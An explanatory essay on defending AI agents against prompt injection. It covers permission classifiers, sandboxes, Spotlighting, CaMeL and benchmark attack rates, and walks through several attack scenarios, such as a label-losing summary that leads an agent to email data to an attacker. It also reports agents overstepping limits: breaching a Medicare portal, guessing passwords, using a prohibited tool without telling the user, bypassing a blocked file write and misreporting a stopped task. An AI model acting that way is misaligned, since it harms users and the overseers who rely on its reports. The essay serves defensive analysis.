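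A reviewer can also misjudge a command because its text doesn't reveal what it does. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command for clearing out a project's temporary files. The project's settings determine what it deletes, so a command that removes leftover files in one folder can destroy the source code in another.

Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks with a harmful tool, each with a "safe twin" that used the same command and a harmless tool. Auto mode blocked few commands of either kind, and 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 71.6% without a reviewer. Both the agent and the classifier in these runs were models from companies other than Anthropic, so the results are better evidence about auto mode's design than about Anthropic's own classifier.

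Their alternative, Caper, runs each command in a disposable copy of the workspace with no internet access and shows the reviewer what changed. If the reviewer objects, Caper restores the earlier state. Harm fell to 7.8%, and Caper blocked only 1% of the safe twins. It would work less well against a tool that caused no harm during the trial run but did damage later. It also cannot undo anything that leaves the computer, so it depends on keeping the network off.

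Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test resistance to prompt injection. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models in auto mode, compared with 5.83% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. But only 0.09% succeeded against the Anthropic models with permission checks switched off, so nearly all the resistance came from the models rather than the classifier. The attackers had also tuned their text against an older model and could not adapt it to the new ones.

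In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that a classifier is better than constant prompts, but wants more independent evidence on prompt injection. He imagines a software package with instructions to use a second package to fetch some model files before running the tests. The second package steals data, but the step would look to a reviewer like a normal part of the job.

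The evidence suggests that automatic review works better than a tired person clicking through prompts. It doesn't show that automatic review works better than a careful person making one important decision, and Anthropic still recommends that people check high-stakes changes themselves.

### Letting agents read and limiting what follows

Microsoft's 2022 block on macros in files from the internet probably caused most people little inconvenience, because they could still open, read, edit and print a document with its macros off. It caused problems mainly for organisations whose shared workbooks needed their macros.

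An agent without outside content loses much more, because it can't summarise a supplier's contract, compare hotels or look up an error message. Windows leaves agents off by default, which protects people who don't want one but not those who turn one on.

Restricting an agent to safe sources is also difficult. Eric Lawrence explains on his blog, text/plain, that no list of trustworthy websites exists, and that reputable sites carry comments, advertisements and other text from strangers. A list of dangerous sites would miss most attacks, because a page with planted instructions may never have done anything that security companies recognise as malicious.

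The macro block separated reading a document from running the program inside it. Agents can have a similar division if they are free to read but face limits on what they do next. Microsoft (2025) calls such limits "deterministic" when they hold regardless of what the model decides. A filter that usually recognises an attack is only "probabilistic". Several products already have narrower defaults of this kind:

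- **Drafting without sending.** Copilot in Outlook can write an email, but the user has to send it. She makes one decision per message, at a point when she has a reason to read it.
- **Working offline.** Codex runs commands without network access and lets them change files only in the current workspace, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Its web searches use a stored index by default, which reduces its exposure to pages that an attacker has just changed.
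- **Removing secrets first.** When Codex runs on OpenAI's servers, a setup stage installs software using the network and any passwords it needs. OpenAI removes the passwords before the agent starts, and the agent then works offline unless the user allows otherwise.
- **Refusing some actions outright.** Anthropic designed auto mode's classifier never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do this must leave auto mode or run the command herself. This default is weaker than the others because a model still has to recognise the action.

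A ban on all commands after an agent has read untrusted material would be too strict for programming, since the agent has to run tests on code that other people wrote. Running commands in a sandbox without network access preserves most of the agent's usefulness. In OpenAI's illustration, about 93% of actions stayed inside the sandbox. The limits must also cover any program the agent starts, because in the Downloads attack Codex launched a second copy of itself outside its sandbox.

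Users will loosen limits that interrupt them too often. If too many routine actions need review, OpenAI's *Auto-review* advises people to adjust the sandbox, for example by adding a particular working folder, rather than train the reviewer to approve them. Microsoft similarly removed unnecessary User Account Control prompts so that the remaining ones would stand out.

Fitting the limits to each task automatically is harder. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) tested models that predicted which permissions a task would need and withheld the rest. One model withheld a required permission in 11% of tasks. Another granted less access overall, which is safer, but withheld a required permission in 21% of tasks.

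*When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined security rules that people had written in Claude Code's instruction files and estimated that the program's built-in controls could enforce at most about a sixth of them. A control can block a folder or a command, but a rule such as "never commit secrets" depends on what a file contains. Users rely on the model to follow the rules that the controls can't enforce.

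Even well-chosen limits on sending and running commands don't stop an agent from writing something false. For example, the Word worm needed only permission to edit a report.

### Marking untrusted text for a model

Microsoft's Spotlighting tries to do for the text in a language model's prompt what the Mark of the Web does for downloaded files. It has three forms:

| Form | What happens to the outside text | What the model learns from its instructions |
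|---|---|---|
| Delimiting | Randomly chosen markers go before and after it | Never obey anything between the markers |
| Datamarking | A special character goes between all the words | Take no instructions from text with this character in it |
| Encoding | A standard code turns it into what looks like gibberish | Decode it for the task, but ignore any instructions in it |

Datamarking and encoding label the whole passage, so the model doesn't have to track where the passage began. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, which introduced the method in 2024, reports that spotlighting cut the success rate of attacks on OpenAI's GPT models from over 50% to below 2%, with little effect on how well the models did their tasks. Microsoft has since offered spotlighting to developers as a preview.

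Spotlighting differs from the Mark of the Web in what enforces the label. Office checks the Mark of the Web and blocks the macro, and nothing in the macro can change that decision. With Spotlighting, the model processes the label and the hostile text together and has to enforce the rule itself, so Microsoft classes Spotlighting as a probabilistic defence.

Coding agents also use a cruder label, the user's decision to trust a folder. Codex recommends read-only access for folders without version control, the record of changes that most software projects keep. Version control is a sensible sign that a folder contains a project, but it doesn't establish who wrote the files. Microsoft's folder permissions for Windows agents also don't depend on whether a file came from the user or a stranger. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, project-defined connectors load without an approval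 prompt when Claude Code runs from a script.

### How a summary loses its label

A label can also disappear during ordinary work. Suppose an agent uses Spotlighting for material from the internet but not for the user's own files:

1. The user downloads a market report from a website, and Windows gives it the Mark of the Web.
2. She asks the agent to summarise the report in a new file called "Project notes". The agent's software sees the label and puts Spotlighting's markers around the text.
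3. One of the report's recommendations is to send new price lists to an outside address for checking. Spotlighting works, so the agent doesn't obey this. It does include the recommendation in the summary, as a faithful summary should.
4. The agent saves the notes. A program on the user's own computer created this file, so Windows doesn't label it. Spotlighting's markers existed only in the prompt and are gone.
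5. A week later, the user asks the agent to prepare a price list and follow the project notes. The agent's software treats the notes as hers and adds no markers. The agent emails the price list to the stranger's address.

The model handled the downloaded report correctly, and the attack succeeded because the software didn't keep track of where a sentence had come from. A reviewer such as auto mode's classifier might still block the email, since the user never mentioned the address. But Anthropic acknowledges a related weakness in the classifier, which isn't given what the agent reads and so can't distinguish details found in a file from details the agent made up.

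Attackers exploited a simpler version of this problem in 2022, when workbooks inside disk images didn't inherit the container's label. An agent's software could label every file the agent writes after reading outside material. Microsoft is researching an approach of this type, called FIDES, which uses information-flow control, a long-established method of tracking data through a system and restricting where it can go.

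Agents read outside material for so many tasks that much of the user's work would soon carry the label if every summary, and every document based on a summary, inherited it. One borrowed sentence would restrict a file that she had otherwise written herself. Somebody would then have to decide when a file was safe enough to lose its label, and if the software asked the user each time, she would be back to answering approval prompts.

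## Where agents differ from scripts

Office can block macros because they are separate from the document's text. In the file format Word has used since 2007, documents with macros have the extension .docm and store the macros in their own component. A mail filter can reject these files by their extension, and antivirus software can scan the component. A company can also remove the macros and deliver a document the recipient can still read.

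A planted instruction is ordinary text, so an attacker can reword it, translate it or spread it over several paragraphs. A filter can't remove everything that looks like an instruction, because the agent may need some of it. For example, an agent preparing an invoice needs the line in a supplier's contract that gives the address for invoices. If an attacker changed the address, the line would look just as legitimate, and the agent could recognise the fraud only by knowing who wrote the line or what the address should be.

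### Only the next token

David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an attack on websites' databases. Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries. The program gives the database a command with a gap in it, such as "find the customer called ___", and supplies the visitor's text separately as the value for the gap. The text cannot change the command, so if a visitor types a command of their own, the database searches for a customer with that name.

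A language model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and the stranger's document as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and repeatedly predicts the next token. Developers can mark where each part begins and train the model to give the user priority, which makes the right behaviour more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

He sees filters, training and markers as attempts to add a distinction that the technology lacks. He particularly distrusts filters that look for known phrases, because attackers can reword those phrases in endless ways. He thinks developers may never fully prevent prompt injection the way they can SQL injection. He also thinks a language model may be the wrong choice for a system whose owner can't accept the remaining risk.

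David C also passes on a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and the programmer Baibhav Bista: when a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. An agent reading a stranger's email would then have no more access to the user's accounts than the stranger has. The rule would stop most of the attacks on agents described so far, but it would also stop an agent from copying the delivery date in a supplier's email into the user's calendar.

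### An operating system without its protections

Operating systems also have to run code that may be hostile, and they manage the risk by limiting what each program can reach. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang et al., 2026) examines how many of those limits exist inside an agent. Ring 0 is a processor's most privileged level, which the core of the operating system uses, while ordinary programs run at ring 3. The title is a metaphor, since an agent normally has the user's permissions, not ring 0 access. However, the agent has no lower level of permission for actions that a stranger's text suggested.

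Li and colleagues took 116 mechanisms from standard textbooks on operating systems. Some were functions, such as reading files, and others were protections, such as memory limits. The researchers looked for a counterpart to each in agents' documentation and source code and in published research:

| Verdict | Meaning | Mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Matched | Works essentially as it does in an operating system | 11 |
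| Degraded | Agents have an equivalent, but it is unreliable because the model can ignore it or an action can go round it | 26 |
| Missing | The researchers found no counterpart | 65 |
| Mutated | Works differently enough that older reasoning doesn't apply | 14 |
| Novel | A problem specific to agents | 9 |

The first four rows already add up to 116, so the "novel" label apparently overlaps with the others. Most of the missing mechanisms are protections. For example, agents have no built-in way to completely undo a half-finished task and no memory limit for each task.

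The researchers ran 13 experiments to test 25 of the mechanisms on three coding agents: Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. All three used the same model, GPT-6.1 Sol, and ran in containers with no internet connection. In some runs, a script replaced the model and requested each action directly, to test whether the agent's software would block the action regardless of what a model decided. The results confirmed 16 of the verdicts, refined seven and changed two from "missing" to "degraded".

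Several of the checks covered only one way of performing an action. Gemini CLI's file tool blocked writes outside the project folder, but in all five runs with a real model, the agent wrote the file through the command line, in four of them after the file tool had blocked it. Claude Code reported that it had stopped a task, but the task was still running. A helper agent could write outside the project folder whenever the agent that started it could.

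Li and colleagues also identify five problems that older defences can't solve without changes:

- **The log.** An agent writes the record of its own actions, and its tools can alter that record. Investigators need a log that the program under suspicion can't change.
- **Saved sessions.** All three agents loaded a forged entry in a saved session as if the user had written it. An attacker would first need to be able to change the user's files.
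- **The clock.** The agents accepted a false time from a tool in all 15 runs. A false date in a note had no effect in 30 runs, because the agents checked the computer's clock.
- **Error messages.** Operating systems report errors as codes, but agents get them as ordinary text, which can influence what they do next.
- **Tokens.** Model providers charge for tokens, so an attacker who keeps an agent busy can run up a bill. Ordinary limits on memory or processor time don't prevent this.

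The first two are less new than the others. Ordinary programs also write logs and reload their own saved files, but they don't usually treat text in those files as new instructions from the user.

Li and colleagues tested whether protections held and report no attack success rates, so their count of 65 missing mechanisms doesn't measure how often agents are attacked or how much damage results. They reached 84 of the 116 verdicts by analysis alone. The count also gives a missing debugger the same weight as a missing privilege boundary.

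The count also doesn't show how well a particular user is protected. It covers only protections inside the agent, so putting the whole agent in a sandbox wouldn't change the count, although it could prevent a great deal of harm. No one was at the keyboard during the experiments to answer approval prompts. Most tests of a real model had only five runs, and even five out of five is compatible with a true rate as low as 57%.

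### Attack rates on desktop agents

Researchers measure attack success rates by planting instructions and counting how often an agent follows them. In several of these tests, agents that operate a desktop by looking at the screen and clicking have done worse than agents that only write code. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's February 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.6. In one coding test, no attack worked in 200 attempts. On a desktop, 17.8% of attacks worked on a single attempt and 78.6% worked within 200 attempts. With Anthropic's extra safeguards on, 57.1% worked within 200 attempts.

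Newer models did much better. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, a report on pre-release tests, describes 14 desktop scenarios. An automated attacker had 200 attempts at each and could adapt its text to the scenario. In September, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reported results from a different test, which the security company Gray Swan ran with attacks from public competitions. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published later that month, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt injection test.

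Independent researchers found higher rates. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SIR*, gave agents 50 tasks that involved reading a web forum and then acting on the computer, such as installing a program. A comment on the forum contained harmful instructions, such as to delete a file or copy out private data. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent did the harm and also finished the user's task, so the user might not notice anything wrong.

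| Model | Test | Attempts | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Xiong and colleagues | Up to 10 per task | 54% of tasks |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Xiong and colleagues | Up to 10 per task | 24% of tasks |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Xiong and colleagues | Up to 10 per task | 28% of tasks |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic, without extra safeguards | 200 per scenario | 7.14% of attempts; 7 of 14 scenarios |
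| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic, without extra safeguards | 200 per scenario | 0.54% of attempts; 1 of 14 scenarios |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic, with a scanner for planted instructions | 200 per scenario | 0.25% of attempts; 1 of 14 scenarios |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Gray Swan, desktop scenarios, without prompt injection safeguards | 15 | 4.1% |

The tests used different tasks and attackers, so their figures can't be compared directly. The samples are also small. The 24% figure from Xiong and colleagues' test represents 12 tasks.

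Opus 5's average success rate of 0.54% comes from 2,800 attempts across 14 scenarios. All of the roughly 15 successes were in one scenario, where about one attempt in 13 worked. If every attempt had the same 0.54% chance, an attacker with 200 attempts would have a 66% chance of breaking any given scenario, and about nine of the 14 would have been broken instead of one. An attacker who finds a weak task can therefore expect to succeed much more often than the average suggests.

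In 2025, when Anthropic had reduced successful attacks on its browser agent to about 1%, it said that this "still represents meaningful risk".

### Why fixed tests understate the risk

The simplest way to test an agent is to try a fixed list of known attacks. The developer can repeat the test for each new model, but real attackers can change their wording when an attack fails. Xiong and colleagues compared the standard test's fixed instruction with their own program, which used another AI model to write attacks and study the failures. The fixed instruction worked on 4% of tasks with Claude Opus 4.8 and none with Gemini 3.5 Flash, while their program succeeded on 24% and 28%, respectively.

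Part of the increase could have come from having ten attempts, so the researchers also ran the program with ten attempts but without letting it learn from failures. It succeeded on only 10% of tasks with Opus 4.8 and 8% with Gemini. Learning from failures therefore more than doubled the success rate for both models.

The program had more information than many attackers would, since it could see the agent's actions and whether each attack had worked. But an attacker could get this information by practising on his own copy of an agent. A lesson the program learned only from attacking Claude Opus 4.6 raised its success rate against Gemini from 8% to 18%. Similarly, malware authors have long tested new files against antivirus software before sending them out.

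A model's score on Gray Swan's benchmark can change when the attacks change. In July, Anthropic reported that attackers had a 2.0% chance of beating Opus 5 within 15 attempts. In September, the figure for the same model was 4.8%, after Gray Swan had expanded the test from 28 scenarios to 37 and from 1,130 attacks to 1,804. The new attacks may not explain the whole rise, because the September test also ran with Anthropic's standard safety filters on, which sent some requests to an older model.

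Anthropic has warned that fixed tests can give "a false sense of security". It stopped using one older benchmark because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases. However, tests with adaptive attackers can overstate the everyday risk. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know exactly how the target has set up its agent, and that repeated attempts make them easier to detect.

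### Planning before reading

Another approach is to design the agent so that hostile text can't choose its actions, even if a model believes the text. David C calls a 2025 paper from Google and the Swiss university ETH Zurich one of the first major publications on this. The paper, by Debenedetti and colleagues, introduced a system called CaMeL. Suppose a user asks an agent to send Bob the document he requested at a meeting, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. CaMeL would handle the request as follows:

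1. A planning model sees the user's request but not the notes. It writes a short program to open the notes, find the address and the name of the document, fetch the document and send it.
2. A second model reads the notes and fills in the address and the name. It has no tools, so it can't send or delete anything.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and records where each piece of information came from.
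4. Before sending the email, the software checks a policy, such as whether this recipient may see the document. If not, it stops or asks the user.

Planted text in the notes can't add a step to the program, because the planning model never receives it. The text could still cause the second model to supply the attacker's address, so the policy check is necessary. The check is part of ordinary software and doesn't depend on a model detecting an attack.

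CaMeL completes fewer tasks than the same kind of agent without its protection. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, it completed 77%, compared with 84% for the unprotected agent. Someone also has to write the policies, and if they are too strict, the user has to answer approval prompts again.

CaMeL is least suited to tasks the user can't specify in advance. If she asks an agent to do whatever a customer requests by email, the planning model can't write the program without the email's contents. A desktop agent has a similar problem, because its next click often depends on what has just appeared on the screen. CaMeL also can't guarantee that the second model's output is accurate, so planted text like that in the Word worm could still falsify a figure in a summary.

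Li and colleagues compared defences using three criteria from a 1972 US Air Force study: a security check should be impossible to bypass, safe from tampering and simple enough to verify. Sandboxes met all three. Designs that separate untrusted text from planning met the first two and partly met the third. Rules in a prompt and Microsoft's Spotlighting, which marks outside text for the model, met none.

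These criteria cover whether a defense guarantees protection, not how well it works in practice. Spotlighting made attacks succeed far less often in Microsoft's tests, and Opus 5's resistance comes largely from training, but neither method offers a guarantee. A well-trained model may be enough for a company that wants to stop most attacks, but a company that must prevent every leak needs a limit that holds even when the model fails.

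### What helps defenders and what helps attackers

Central updates are the defenders' clearest advantage compared with the 1990s. Microsoft's safer AutoRun setting took nearly two years to reach existing computers, but the fix for EchoLeak reached every Copilot customer at once. A developer can also make an agent more resistant to attack by replacing its model, whereas Excel never became better at blocking a malicious macro once the user had enabled it. In Anthropic's desktop test, attack attempts succeeded about one-thirteenth as often against Claude Opus 5 as against Opus 4.8, which came out about two months earlier.

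But a central update can't fix everything. It may leave behind an instruction file on the user's computer or a setting that an attacker has changed. Customers can also choose weaker models. In Gray Swan's July test, attackers had a 20.0% chance of beating GPT-5.6 Sol within 15 attempts, and a 43.9% chance of beating Luna, a less capable version of GPT-5.6. Moving to a newer model doesn't always help either, since the Word worm still worked after Microsoft switched to one.

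Defenders also have more experience and can combine several protections. Some virus scanners still missed Concept almost a year after it appeared. Today, government institutes in Britain and the United States help design tests for agents, and some developers publish results when they release a model. In Anthropic's browser test, attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.08% in auto mode, which checks what the agent reads and what it does. However, Anthropic was testing its own product, and extra protection helped much less on the desktop, where a scanner for planted instructions reduced the success rate of attacks on Opus 4.8 only from 7.14% to 5.11%.

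Companies have adopted agents quickly, which helps attackers. Li and colleagues calculate that agents acquired most of the functions of an operating system in about three years, whereas operating systems developed their protections over five decades. Developers added file access, helper agents, add-ons and scheduled tasks one at a time, usually without the matching protection. Each new function also gives attackers something else to misuse through hostile text.

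Broad permissions make each successful attack more damaging. An attacker who hijacks an agent with access to a user's files, email and command line doesn't need separate malware for each. The attacker can also use another AI model to write variations of the malicious text. In Xiong and colleagues' test, the tasks that eventually failed did so after an average of one to three attempts, depending on the model under attack.

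David C recommends that companies log an agent's failed actions, because an attacker usually has to refine his text and may reveal himself while doing so. The logs help less if he has already practised elsewhere.

Central updates do more than the defenders' other advantages to correct past failures, because they shorten the time a known attack keeps working. They help less against attacks that nobody has reported yet. The damage from those attacks depends mainly on the agent's permissions, which developers and customers often expand to make the agent more useful.

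### Harm without an attacker

A macro steals files only if its author wrote it to, but an agent works out its own steps and can do harm that nobody planned. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal without an outside attacker directing it. According to Information Age, the government did not hear about it until September. Australia's prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

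Anthropic's models have also broken into real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases, all from security tests built by the same outside partner. The testers told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet, and Claude gained access to computers of organisations unrelated to the test.

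The conditions were unusual because the testers had asked for hacking and had turned off the safeguards that Anthropic's released models have. Humans also made the mistake about the internet connection. But the cases were hard to find. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three of the four and missed the set of records containing the other. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

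Agents also sometimes get around restrictions during ordinary work. Anthropic's July system card describes an early version of Opus 5 that was accidentally logged out of a service during a test and tried to get back in by guessing common passwords. In another case, a nearly finished version used a command-line tool to open a web page, which its instructions prohibited, and did not tell the user. Anthropic found attempts to get around safety filters or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored.

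In these cases the agent was trying to complete a task and treated a restriction as an obstacle. Gemini CLI did much the same in Li and colleagues' experiment when it wrote a file through the command line after the file tool had blocked the write. A filter for planted instructions can't prevent this, because no one has planted any. A sandbox or an account with limited access can still block the action, provided it covers every route the agent could take.
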